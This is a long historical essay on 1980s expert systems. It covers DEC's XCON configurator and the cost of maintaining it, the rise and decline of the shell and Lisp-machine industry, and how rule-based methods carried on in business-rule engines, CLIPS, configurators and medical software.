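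McDermott also acknowledges some luck. He and a colleague nearly began with DEC's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and looser rules for combining them. If they had, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted R1. In late 1980 the developers added the ability to plan where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room. For this task the program did have to search for a layout that satisfied all the customer's constraints.

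### What happened in the factory

DEC would not pay for the work until it had seen a demonstration. The first version took three person-months, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules, and he was somewhat surprised that special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Experts had trouble listing these exceptions in advance, but recognised them when the program's output was wrong.

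In October and November 1979 DEC tested the program on 50 recent orders, and six experts who checked the results found 12 mistakes. Ten of these concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out, and the experts thought the program would probably do a better job than people, whose attention could lapse. This is weaker evidence than the blinded test of MYCIN, because the experts knew they were checking a program, nobody configured the same orders by hand for comparison, and the developers corrected errors after every ten orders. But the orders were real, and DEC wanted to know whether the program was good enough to use, not whether it was better than its staff.

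People at DEC expected the program to get at least 90 per cent of orders right before long, but its first year of use was disappointing. From May to December 1980, the factory staff who checked its output filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The causes were spread fairly evenly over five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, mistakes in typing in the order, and false alarms. If each report concerned a different order, wrong or missing rules affected about 16 per cent of orders and wrong component data another 8 per cent. McDermott attributed the program's performance to its having processed only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place.

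XCON also caused trouble when it worked as designed. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and XCON added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about this. The factory's practice was to assemble whatever it could and ask the customer about the rest, so diagrams that included parts nobody had ordered were useless to the technicians. The developers made XCON configure such orders a second time without the incomplete portions.

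Later accounts commonly report that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. They rarely explain how anyone measured this, but a large improvement on 1980 is plausible, since every problem report was in effect another test. Meanwhile, the number of rules kept rising:

| Date | Rules | What XCON covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Simple VAX-11/780 orders |
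| September 1979 | 750 | VAX-11/780 orders in general |
| June 1980 | 500 | The same, after a rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | Also the VAX-11/750, special customer requirements and floor plans |
| About 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States and some other machines |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All DEC systems sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | |
| 1989 | 10,129 | |

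The figures up to 1980 are McDermott's. The figure of 2,500 comes from *R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a DEC employee. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, KubeDojo's later summary of the developers' papers, gives the count for November 1983 and adds that the database had grown to 5,500 component descriptions. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the figure of 6,200.

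### Two estimates of the savings

XCON was famous for its financial benefits. Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems explained that it had shortened VAX delivery times by months.

*Time*'s late-1980s article *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts XCON's savings at $25 million a year, without a source or breakdown for the estimate. Other accounts attribute the $25 million to faster assembly, happier customers and fewer free components sent out to make up for technicians' errors. Happier customers are hard to value in dollars, so the total must depend partly on judgement. The article is also imprecise about other details. XCON started in a factory in 1980, and a companion program called XSEL helped salespeople, but the article dates XCON to 1981 and describes it as a program that helped salesmen choose parts.

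The higher figure, more than $40 million a year, was DEC's own claim. Haigh reports that it covered XCON and a related system together, so the two estimates may not conflict. But DEC had a reason to estimate generously, because it sold computers to people who wanted to build expert systems.

Even the lower estimate of XCON's savings is well above the cost of maintaining it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh, who cites *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), a retrospective by members of DEC's own team. If each cost the company $150,000 a year including overheads, which seems high for the time, the total was about $9 million a year. That leaves out computers and the factory staff who checked the output, but it includes people who worked on systems other than XCON. On these figures, XCON would have lost money only if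 the lower estimate overstated its savings almost threefold. It therefore probably paid for itself, though the figures are too rough to show exactly how much it saved.

### Why one change led to others

Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. In 1980 DEC planned a group of 12: a manager, five people to maintain the rules, three to collect component data and three to fit the program into the company's procedures. DEC later set up a 14-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

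Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules were changing every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

Supporting a new product can mean changing old rules that don't mention it, although rules look independent on the page and McDermott, in his 1980 report, called refining and extending such a program "quite easy". Suppose DEC introduces a fast disk drive that can't share an adaptor with other drives. A maintainer adds a correct new rule to the four above: IF the subtask is attaching drives AND a fast drive is unattached AND a drive adaptor has no drives, THEN attach the drive and mark the adaptor as full. Now a customer orders five ordinary drives, one fast drive and one drive adaptor. Add-adaptor doesn't add the second adaptor that the order needs, because six drives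 are within the limit of eight for one adaptor. Attach-drive treats the fast drive like any other and may put it on the same adaptor as the rest. The maintainer has to change both of these old rules.

The order in which rules fire also causes trouble. Move-on fires after Add-adaptor and Add-cabinet only because its single condition is also a condition of both. If someone made it stricter by adding "AND the order includes memory", it would use a fact that Add-adaptor doesn't, and the engine would no longer give Add-adaptor priority. Move-on might then fire on the first cycle, and the program would leave the subtask without adding the adaptor. A programmer couldn't see this from the text of either rule. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a University of Maryland report, lists the same complaints from programmers of large rule-based systems: rules that fire when they shouldn't,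 rules that fire in the wrong order, and changes that are awkward to make. It attributes these problems to the way rule languages control which rule runs next.

When XCON's developers rewrote the program in 1980 in a newer version of its language, they expected the main benefit to be clearer rules, and McDermott was surprised to end up with a third fewer rules. About 150 disappeared because they were redundant, too specific or needlessly complicated. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable in such a task but likely to leave the rules "convoluted", and he predicted that one rewrite would not be enough.

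DEC began another rewrite of XCON in the mid-1980s, using a new rule language of its own, RIME. The company also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, because the whole system had become too complex for one person. The evaluation by Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, and at least one of its authors, Judith Bachant, worked on XCON at DEC, so it isn't enough to establish how much the new language helped in the long run. But RIME was still a language for writing rules, so after seven years of trouble with maintenance, DEC evidently thought the remedy was to organise the rules better.

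### A changing product line or a poor method?

Much of the maintenance would have been necessary with any method. When DEC launched a new disk drive, somebody had to add it to the program, just as somebody would have had to tell a technical editor about it. XCON's job also kept expanding. Of the 350 or so rules its developers added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied missing knowledge. The rest gave the program new abilities, such as planning floor layouts. This kind of growth is a sign that people found the program useful.

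AT&T's PROSE, which configured telephone equipment from 1990, is partly comparable to XCON. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some of the products PROSE handled changed almost as fast as DEC's, at close to 40 to 50 per cent a year. PROSE was also symbolic AI, but its product knowledge was mainly descriptions rather than instructions about what to do next. Engineers used a language called C-Classic to describe types of equipment and the limits on their parts.

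One kind of shelf, for example, has seven slots, which line cards share with monitoring cards. The engineer states that the number of line cards can be at most seven minus the number of monitoring cards. If a customer wants two monitoring cards, C-Classic calculates that at most five line cards will fit. If the customer also wants 168 telephone lines, at 28 lines per card, those lines need six cards. The program reports the contradiction, whichever requirement was entered first, and leaves the customer to decide what to give up. The same description can also be used to check an order worked out by hand, whereas XCON's rules were written as steps in building a configuration.

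C-Classic also checked the descriptions against each other whenever an engineer loaded them, and caught many mistakes before anyone ran the program. Wright and colleagues say this made frequent changes manageable. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, a switching system that could cost more than a million dollars, the team updated the descriptions without changing the two layers of software above them. Seven people had produced the first version in eight months.

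This suggests that the form of the knowledge mattered, but the comparison is not a fair test. The team that built PROSE also wrote the account of it, which gives no figures for the hours spent on each change and lists benefits the team expected rather than measured. PROSE also kept a separate body of knowledge for each product, and Wright and colleagues describe the system as "moderately sized", while XCON had to cover nearly everything DEC sold. Even descriptions might have become hard to manage on that scale. AT&T also still needed procedural programming. Descriptions made up only 15 per cent of the code for the first product, and conventional software did most of the rest, including the search for the cheapest arrangement of equipment.

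DEC's product line probably determined how many changes XCON needed, while the style of XCON's rules made each change more expensive than necessary. Only the style of the rules counts against the method, and it counts against large collections of loosely ordered rules more than against written knowledge in general. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), who worked on a rule-based system for the Hubble Space Telescope, observed that very few such programs had ever entered operation. DEC could afford a permanent team because it configured so many expensive computers, and a company with a smaller problem might have faced similar upkeep for much less return.

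## How the expert-system industry grew and why it shrank

Most companies that read about XCON's savings had no university researcher to write a similar program for them. In the early 1980s an industry grew up to sell them software, computers and specialist help.

### Shells, Lisp machines and their buyers

The software was usually an expert-system shell like EMYCIN, and buyers were supposed to add their own rules. Four companies, known in the trade as the Gang of Four, led this market. The figures below come from Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), an MIT thesis that draws on press reports and more than twenty interviews.

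| Company | Founded | Funding by 1986 | Main shell | Major investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | Lockheed, Ford |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | Public shareholders |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | S.1 | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | DEC, Texas Instruments, Boeing |

These firms wrote most of their early shells in Lisp, the main AI programming language of the period, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. MIT's AI laboratory had designed a workstation for Lisp in the 1970s, and two companies were founded in 1980 to sell it. Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) charged $100,000 for each of the dozen or so machines it sold in its first year. Symbolics soon overtook it and had 58 per cent of the market by 1986. Before writing any rules, a customer who chose KEE in the mid-1980s paid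 about $60,000 for the shell and tens of thousands more for a machine to run it on.

The buyers were mostly large companies with their own AI groups, such as General Electric and General Motors. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites typical estimates of about $1 billion for commercial investment in 1985. Sales of expert systems that year came to only $74 million, according to Phillips. If both figures are roughly right, most of the money was probably spent on companies' own staff and computers rather than on products from shell vendors.

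Many customers also owned part of their supplier. General Motors paid $3 million for 11 per cent of Teknowledge in 1984. The next year Ford put about $14 million into Inference through shares, development contracts and technology agreements. Some of the vendors' revenue therefore came from their own shareholders, which made it a poor guide to what other companies would pay.

High sales also did not always mean that the products were in use. In 1985 the computer company Sperry agreed to buy $42 million of Lisp machines from Texas Instruments over three years, when the whole market was worth $85 million a year. It also agreed to pay IntelliCorp $4 million for consulting and the right to market KEE. Sperry was working with Northwest Orient Airlines on SeatAdvisor, a program that used KEE on Texas Instruments machines to get the best price for each seat. After merging with another airline, Northwest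 decided that the project was a distraction and stopped it. The sales that Texas Instruments and IntelliCorp had made to Sperry did not depend on whether an airline ended up with a working system.

### Public money and the Japanese threat

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry budgeted about $500 million over ten years for the Fifth Generation project. In a 1981 speech in Tokyo, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international cooperation. As soon as he was home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it, as Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. In a 1983 book, he and Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan could use the project to become the world's dominant industrial power, and that the United States needed a large programme of its own. Feigenbaum had co-founded both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp,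 so he stood to gain from such a programme. He later said the book had been a huge influence in getting Congress to support the Strategic Computing Initiative.

Garvey thinks the Japanese project posed no real threat, because it was basic research and included no plans for commercial products. But it prompted new spending in the United States and Europe. The American Strategic Computing Initiative was to cost about $1 billion over a decade, Britain's Alvey programme $500 million, and the European programme ESPRIT $1.5 billion over five years. Only part of this money went to expert systems. Alvey also funded work on chips, software engineering and speech, and the Strategic Computing Initiative funded work on parallel computers.

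Some of the American money reached the shell vendors through defence contractors. Phillips reports that the Strategic Computing Initiative gave aerospace firms $700 million to become expert in AI. That figure seems too high for a $1 billion programme with so many other aims, but the money did affect vendors. Brad Allen of Inference told the Computer History Museum meeting that his company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping its product. He called this an illusion, because the buyers were all early adopters. Once they had tried the software, they decided it was too expensive or they could do the work themselves. Other firms hardly looked for a commercial market. Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems, which had a lot of DARPA funding, said at another session there that its founders had not set out to make money.

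### A forecast ten times too high

In 1986, forecasts of AI sales for 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts actual sales at around $400 million. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, says that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size. The two accounts may draw on the same press reports, and Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

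The most detailed estimates come from a trade newsletter that Paul Harmon edited. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) describes its method as "less than scientific". Harmon's staff asked vendors and users for figures, made discreet calls and adjusted the results until they were more or less consistent. A rival report from the research firm Ovum gave figures about twice as high.

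| Measure | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-system sales | 1985 | $74 million | Phillips |
| Lisp machine sales | 1986 | $200 million | Phillips |
| Income of US expert-system tool vendors, including consulting | 1988 | $88 million | Cutter Information Corp. |
| The same | 1989 | $105 million | Cutter Information Corp. |
| Expert-system sales, 1986 forecast | 1990 | $800 million | Phillips |

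These rows measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. But even if the newsletter's figures were half what they should have been, as Ovum claimed, tool vendors in 1989 were earning only about a quarter of what had been forecast for 1990.

The newsletter also shows that vendors' income still grew by 19 per cent in 1989. Companies that depended on Lisp had been in trouble since 1987, but income from shells for mainframes, the large computers that ran most corporate data processing, had doubled to $22 million. Harmon's newsletter announced in January 1990 that the AI winter was over. Investors seemed to agree, and in June a public share offering valued AICorp, one of the two leading vendors of mainframe shells, at $80 million.

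The recovery didn't last. AICorp merged with its main competitor, Aion, in 1992, and a data-warehousing company absorbed the combined firm in 1995. The Gang of Four survived longer than people often suppose, but mostly by moving into other work. Teknowledge lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million in 1988 and merged with a maker of factory computer systems. IntelliCorp made its last profit of the period in 1989. Inference moved into software for call centres, and Carnegie Group relied on custom projects until a British company bought it for $35 million in 1998.

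The industry therefore shrank in two stages, which may have had different causes. Lisp machines and Lisp-based shells declined first, from about 1987, and shells for ordinary computers followed in the early 1990s.

### Cheap workstations and defence cuts

Cheaper computers clearly account for the end of the Lisp machine. A specialised processor has to perform much better than general-purpose ones to justify its price, but companies such as Sun sold enough ordinary workstations to pay for much faster improvement than Lisp machine makers could. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Tom Knight, who had helped design the original MIT machine, told Phillips that Symbolics still had a much better product but it cost twice as much. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy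 in January 1993.

Shell vendors that stayed with Lisp too long suffered. When Feigenbaum tried to get IntelliCorp's software into everyday use at the oil company Shell, the computing managers thought he was crazy to ask them to install Lisp. But Teknowledge announced at the end of 1985 that it was switching to C, a widely used language that ran on ordinary machines, and it too was in serious trouble within three years. Cheap computers lowered the total price of an expert system, which should have helped the vendors, but they also brought cheap competitors. VP-Expert, a shell for personal computers, had a list price of $249 and was often discounted. It had sold about 60,000 copies by the start of 1990, many of them to schools. Its sales doubled in 1989, yet by the newsletter's estimate total income from small shells fell from $11 million to $6.5 million.

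Britain offers a rough test of whether the price of hardware was the main obstacle to expert systems, because it largely did without the expensive machines. In a survey first prepared for the Alvey programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that American workstation software had made little impact on British business, which mainly used British shells on personal computers. The systems in operation were relatively simple. If price had been the main obstacle, expert systems should have spread further in Britain as companies got used to them. But a later survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that they were making very little use of the technology, often only in routine roles.

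Cuts in government spending hurt some firms badly. DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987 and moved its computing funds towards high-performance numerical work. In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which had provided 40 per cent of its revenue. But the newsletter estimated that defence and other government agencies accounted for only 24 per cent of expert-system use around 1989. Losing part of that would not have ruined an industry with healthy demand from other customers.

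Inference had weaker ties than its rivals to the university laboratories that DARPA favoured, so it had to find more private customers. Phillips credits this with helping the company survive the cuts. But from 1988 to 1990 its consulting unit brought in most of its revenue and all of its profit, while its shell made no profit.

### Who was going to write the rules?

Other vendors' accounts show the same pattern. In the second half of 1985, services made up half of Teknowledge's sales and software only a quarter. Custom projects brought in 90 per cent of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986. Customers evidently wanted expert systems but could not build them from a shell without a great deal of help. That was bad for the vendors, because they needed more consultants to take on more projects, whereas copying software costs almost nothing. Investors had paid for a software business and kept pressing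 for products.

Customers might have needed help because the shells were too complicated or because the knowledge was too hard to get. There is some evidence for the first. Douglas Lenat, who had advised Inference, recalled that customers usually began by turning off ART's advanced features because they didn't understand them. Reid Smith of the oil-services company Schlumberger thought the second mattered more. He said at the Computer History Museum meeting that most of the work was getting knowledge into the system, and that the shells may not have helped much with that. The first prototype of the American Express Authorizer's Assistant, which had 520 rules, took six months, and the project needed a fair amount of consulting from Inference.

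The later experience of some vendors supports Smith. After spending the 1990s looking for a new market, several found one in banks and government agencies that wanted to automate their own procedures. Harmon explained that this knowledge was very easy to capture because it was already in the organisations' rulebooks. The technology was much the same as before, but it sold better when nobody had to interview an expert.

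Supplying the knowledge that shells lacked was not enough to make a business, as the failure of two companies that sold complete expert systems shows. Applied Expert Systems sold a program for personal financial planning, and Palladian sold a $95,000 advisory program for finance directors, built on the knowledge of MIT management professors. Palladian raised more than $20 million, probably never sold more than about $3 million in a year, and closed in 1989. Applied Expert Systems depended on one insurance company, Travelers, which withdrew when changes in tax law ended the tax shelters it had been creating. Applied Expert Systems' annual revenue fell from over $8 million to $2 million "in a day". Both companies had also tied their programs to Lisp machines, so their failure doesn't prove that customers had no use for ready-made systems.

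Companies also had to keep their systems' knowledge up to date. Feigenbaum put this cost for XCON at $2.7 million a year in 1987, and few other companies could afford that.

Most lists of causes, including Senator's, mention brittleness, a tendency to fail badly on cases just outside what the rules cover. There is less evidence that it drove customers away. A commenter on Software Memories, who worked for a company that sold a competing product, recalled expert systems for diagnosing faults in computer networks that gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their rules and could handle only a couple of updates a second. Brittleness was a real weakness of the method and may have kept some prototypes from going into use, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on sales.

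### Promises and managers

Inflated claims made the disappointment worse. Symbolics sold many machines to companies that didn't know what to do with them. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. One man who earned a large bonus for helping the company raise money recalls in Software Memories that he suggested showing something more serious and was told the company lacked the resources. He wrote that he should have paid more attention to his alarm at this answer. In Britain, the consultancy Butler Cox (1987) presented expert systems to senior managers as "an opportunity for business now" the same year LMI went bankrupt.

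Some analysts were more careful. In a market report, INPUT (1985) cited Ada Lovelace's remark that people tend first to overrate and then to undervalue new developments, and said this was certain to happen to expert systems. Exaggeration explains why sales fell so far short of the forecasts, but not why sales were small. People also made wild claims about the internet in the late 1990s, and its use kept growing after the dot-com crash.

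There is also plenty of evidence of bad management. IntelliCorp had five chief executives in a few years. Symbolics began selling its next machine before it was ready, which stopped orders for the current one, and then, to record the sales, shipped machines that didn't work. In 1986 it also signed ten-year leases on offices that it soon couldn't fill. Peter Friedland, a co-founder of IntelliCorp, argued that none of this was unusual, since few start-ups in any field last ten years under the same name. Burton Grad, who was chairing the meeting, disagreed strongly. He said that individual companies disappear in every part of the software business, but that the markets for databases and desktop publishing had grown enormously while the market for expert systems had not.

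### Why the database companies did better

Thomas Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases in Communications of the ACM. A relational database keeps information in tables, such as one for customers and another for payments, and lets users combine them to answer questions nobody planned for. Both technologies started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. IBM's research division and the University of California, Berkeley, built impressive prototypes of relational databases, and start-ups with close ties to universities turned the idea into products while Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were growing. Both fields produced Turing Award winners, but the database companies prospered, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

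This comparison weakens several of the explanations above. The founders' academic background can't have been decisive, because database companies shared it. Poor leadership can't have been decisive either. Haigh said at the Computer History Museum meeting that somebody would have become a billionaire from databases even without Oracle's Larry Ellison, and he recalled that the head of one competitor went to prison.

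Haigh's own explanation is that most companies could not build the skills they needed to use expert systems, especially after a shortage of AI specialists pushed up wages. That fits the vendors' dependence on consulting. But difficulty alone does not deter customers. Friedland observed that the business software of companies such as SAP is also extremely hard to install, and Grad's rule of thumb was that companies spend five times as much on installing and maintaining such a system as on the software itself. Large companies pay because they can't manage without the software. McCune made a similar point about databases, which replaced systems every company already had. Few companies had anything an expert system could directly replace.

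Denny Brown of Teknowledge thought it also mattered that databases had a common language, SQL, which let customers and programmers carry their skills from one product to another. Expert-system shells had no such language. Other veterans replied that standards come after success, and that there had been too little success in the 1980s to make a standard worthwhile.

Relational databases and expert-system shells also differed in how customers filled them. Both were empty when sold, but a card company could fill its payment table with records that clerks and machines were already making. To get a rule about suspicious payments, someone had to question an investigator, write down the answer and test it, then repeat the work when fraudsters changed their methods. Selling an empty product was a good business when customers could fill it through their ordinary work. This suggests that the knowledge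 acquisition bottleneck contributed to the shell vendors' trouble, although the two products differed in too many ways for one comparison to settle the matter.

### What became of the systems in use

The vendors' decline doesn't show what happened to the programs their customers had built. Many companies did put expert systems to work. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97 per cent of the papers dated from 1986 or later. But people rarely publish papers about systems that fail, and we can't tell from a published description how long a system lasted.

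Gill started with a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems, traced an important subset of them in a telephone survey, and gathered detailed information on each. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The most significant causes appeared to be managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company could not manage the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Gill concluded that the short lives of many systems were not due to technical or economic failure.

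Independent evidence supports parts of this. Northwest cancelled SeatAdvisor after its merger, a clear example of shifting priorities. *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success* (Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal, 1995) also stresses users' attitudes and the system's effect on their jobs, along with the choice of expert and more restraint in buying shells. MYCIN had already shown that a program could give good advice and still not fit into its users' working day.

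The true share still in use may have been lower than one third, because a telephone survey can miss systems whose owners no longer remember them, and most of those had probably been abandoned. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how long other software lasted. Companies replace ordinary software too, and if only half of their other new programs from the mid-1980s had lasted until 1992, the record of expert systems would look unremarkable.

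The finding about causes depends on what people at each company said. Anyone who had helped build or pay for a system had a reason to remember that it worked and that something else caused the trouble. This bias is probably stronger for vague judgements, such as whether a system met its economic objectives, than for plain events, such as a developer's departure.

The larger difficulty is that managerial and technical causes are hard to separate. If a payroll program's author leaves, another programmer can usually take over, but XCON's maintainers first needed about a year of training. Under Gill's categories, a system that fell out of use after a smaller company lost the one person who understood its rules counts as a management failure. But if the knowledge had been stored in a better form, someone else might have been able to take over. Two of his four main causes, the loss of developers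 and the move to maintenance, can be read this way. The study is therefore better evidence that early expert systems did their jobs than that better management could have kept them in use.

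## Where expert-system methods went after the 1980s

A few expert systems outlasted almost every company that sold the tools for building them. PDS, which diagnoses faults in power-station equipment, went into use in 1985. Thirty years later Siemens was still using it to monitor more than 1,200 turbines and generators, according to Reid Smith's *Engelmore Lecture* (2016). Smith thinks expert systems "disappeared into the fabric" of computing rather than dying out.

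IF–THEN logic alone doesn't prove that a later program descends from expert systems, since that logic is older than they are. Shared code, shared developers or an inference engine would be better evidence.

### Business-rule engines

A business-rule engine applies a company's policies, such as who qualifies for a loan, and keeps them separate from the rest of the company's software. ADTmag's *Business rules are back* (2002) cites an estimate by an analyst at the research firm Gartner that the market for these engines was about $300 million. American vendors of expert-system tools had earned about a third as much in 1989.

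Several business-rule products came directly from the expert-system industry. Computer Associates was selling the mainframe shell Aion as a business-rule product in 2002. A later market survey by Bloor Research includes ARTEnterprise, a descendant of Inference's ART. ILOG was one of the first expert-system companies and wrote its first product in Lisp, according to BizRules' *BRE Family Tree*. *IBM Decides to Give Decision Engine an Update* (Woodie, 2013) reports that IBM paid $340 million for ILOG in 2008, though ILOG also sold optimisation software. IBM still sells ILOG's rule engine as Operational Decision Manager.

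These engines still keep rules separate from the program that applies them, but they are usually not used to capture an expert's private knowledge. Providence Washington Insurance, for example, used ILOG's engine to replace a thick underwriting manual, so its rules were already on paper. Many engines also do less reasoning than the old shells. Gartner distinguished products that could only do simple forward chaining from those that could also chain backward, and named ten vendors in the second group.

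Vendors promised that business staff could change the rules without programmers. Developers still wrote the rules at the Westfield Group, an insurer that had moved from Aion to a newer engine, Blaze Advisor. Westfield was still pleased, because it could now issue a policy overnight instead of in two weeks. Some of that gain must have come from letting outside agents enter applications themselves, which the old mainframe system had not allowed.

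Drools, a free rule engine, shows the inheritance most clearly. Its manual, Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, describes a production memory for rules, a working memory for facts and an agenda of rules that are ready to fire, much as in XCON. In one of its examples, a rule concludes that anyone under 18 is a child, and another gives every child a child's bus pass. When someone turns 18, the engine withdraws the conclusion and then the pass, although no rule tells it to cancel either. This feature, truth maintenance, also comes from AI research of the 1970s. But many customers may never need it. The manual suggests a simpler mode for jobs such as checking mortgage eligibility, which handles each case separately and doesn't revise its conclusions.

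Rule engines still appear to be widely used. In October 2026 IBM was advertising that Israel's health ministry had used Operational Decision Manager to decide the vaccination status of more than nine million citizens during the COVID-19 pandemic, and could change a rule in 30 minutes. This is a vendor's account of a favourable case, but IBM also cites a 2026 comparison of competing vendors, so other companies sell similar products. Drools, another rule engine, is also in active development, and Apache KIE's *KIE 10.2.0 release*, which was out by June 2026, lists fixes to it.

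### From XCON to CLIPS

The clearest line of descent runs from XCON to CLIPS, a free programming language from NASA. XCON used the rule language OPS5. Senator recounts that the company Inference derived ART from OPS5, and that ART influenced CLIPS, which NASA's Johnson Space Center began in 1985. CLIPS finds matching rules with the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy published in 1982. Rete stores partial matches and, when a fact changes, updates only the matches that involve it, whereas a naive engine would compare every rule with every fact on each cycle.

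NASA wanted expert systems that could run on ordinary computers as parts of larger programs, so its developers wrote CLIPS in C instead of Lisp. Riley's *CLIPS C Language Integrated Production System* reports more than 5,000 users around 1994, including people at every NASA site and in all branches of the military. The source code cost $350 in 1993, and CLIPS has been free to anyone since 1996.

CLIPS is still used in robotics, and its rules still run on a Rete network. In *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025), Viehmann, Swoboda and colleagues connected it to ROS 2, the standard software framework for robots. In their simplest example, a rule raises a warning if either coordinate of a simulated turtle falls below 1 or rises above 10. They also combined CLIPS with a separate planning program to control robots in the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition.

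CLIPS appears to have a small, active community rather than wide use. Its website lists 13 notable applications, ten from 1998 or earlier and none after 2005. As of April 2026, SourceForge's *Activity for CLIPS Rule Based Programming Language* still showed Riley adding code to a new version.

### Configurators, databases and firewalls

Product configurators also have a documented link to expert systems. Joe Liemandt and fellow students founded Trilogy in 1990 after learning about AI from Feigenbaum and others at Stanford. Phillips describes their product as a generic XCON that sales teams could adapt to their own company's products. It combined rules with constraints, as AT&T's PROSE did. Unlike a shell, it came with a fair amount of built-in knowledge. Hewlett-Packard signed a $3.5 million deal for it, and by 1999 Trilogy had more than 800 employees. Large business-software vendors still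 sell configurators.

Another company of the 1990s, i2 Technologies, did even better, with revenue of $362 million in 1998. Its founder came from Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, and it took over two scheduling systems from Carnegie Group. But i2's software worked largely by modelling the flow of goods through factories and suppliers, so it probably owed more to the expert-system industry's people than to that industry's methods.

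The evidence for databases is weaker. Senator writes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems, which fits Feigenbaum's story about the Oracle staff at his tutorial. Most databases now support triggers, which run code whenever a table changes. A trigger that flags every payment above $5,000 looks like a production rule. But database designers had their own reasons to want this feature, and neither Senator nor Feigenbaum shows that Oracle took it from AI.

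Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that rule-based automation was central to network security as that field emerged in the 1990s. Riley lists network security among the uses of CLIPS, so at least some of the early programs were expert systems. A typical firewall is much simpler. It checks each packet of data against a list of rules and applies the first one that matches, so it needs no inference engine. Although firewalls are widely used in 2026, their rules are therefore poor evidence that expert systems survived.

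### Medicine and the Semantic Web

Hospital record systems now routinely warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Each alert has the form of an if-then rule, such as "IF the patient is allergic to penicillin AND the order is for penicillin, THEN show a warning." It avoids two of MYCIN's practical problems, because it uses data already in the computer and appears while the doctor is working. But a typical alert tests only two or three facts, without chaining or certainty factors, and a programmer who had never heard of MYCIN could have written it. Programs that suggest diagnoses, such as DXplain, are much more closely related to the expert systems of the 1980s.

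Like expert systems, medical terminologies contain written knowledge about types of things, but they leave out the rules. The Unified Medical Language System, which links the vocabularies of different medical databases, covered 875,255 concepts under 2.14 million names by January 2003. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records used in dozens of countries, also defines many of its terms in a formal logic. If bacterial pneumonia is defined as an inflammation of the lung caused by bacteria, a program can infer that it is both a lung disease and a bacterial infection.

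This kind of logic goes back to KL-ONE, a language that AI researchers designed in the late 1970s. C-Classic, the language used in AT&T's PROSE, belongs to the same family, as does OWL, a language for writing ontologies on the web. An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they are related. Suppose an ontology includes the rule that whatever issues a payment card is a bank, and a record lists Firm X as the issuer of card 12. An OWL program infers that Firm X is a bank, whereas an ordinary database would either store the record unchanged or reject it because Firm X isn't on the list of banks. Since KL-ONE came from research on representing knowledge in general, these languages are more a legacy of symbolic AI as a whole than of expert systems.

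OWL was part of the Semantic Web, a plan that Tim Berners-Lee and others published in 2001. Under the plan, websites would provide data in a form that programs could reason about, and software agents would use it to run errands for people. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a research boom that lasted from about 2000 to 2010 and then faded. The agents never arrived in the form the planners expected. The data formats were more successful, and many web pages now carry structured descriptions for search engines, though these seldom involve much logical inference.

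Pitkäranta and Hyvönen argue that histories of AI have forgotten this work. They found no mention of the Semantic Web or software agents in 16 charts of AI's ups and downs, most of which show an AI winter in those years. The standard classification of computing research puts the Semantic Web under information systems rather than AI, although its central ideas are logic and knowledge representation.

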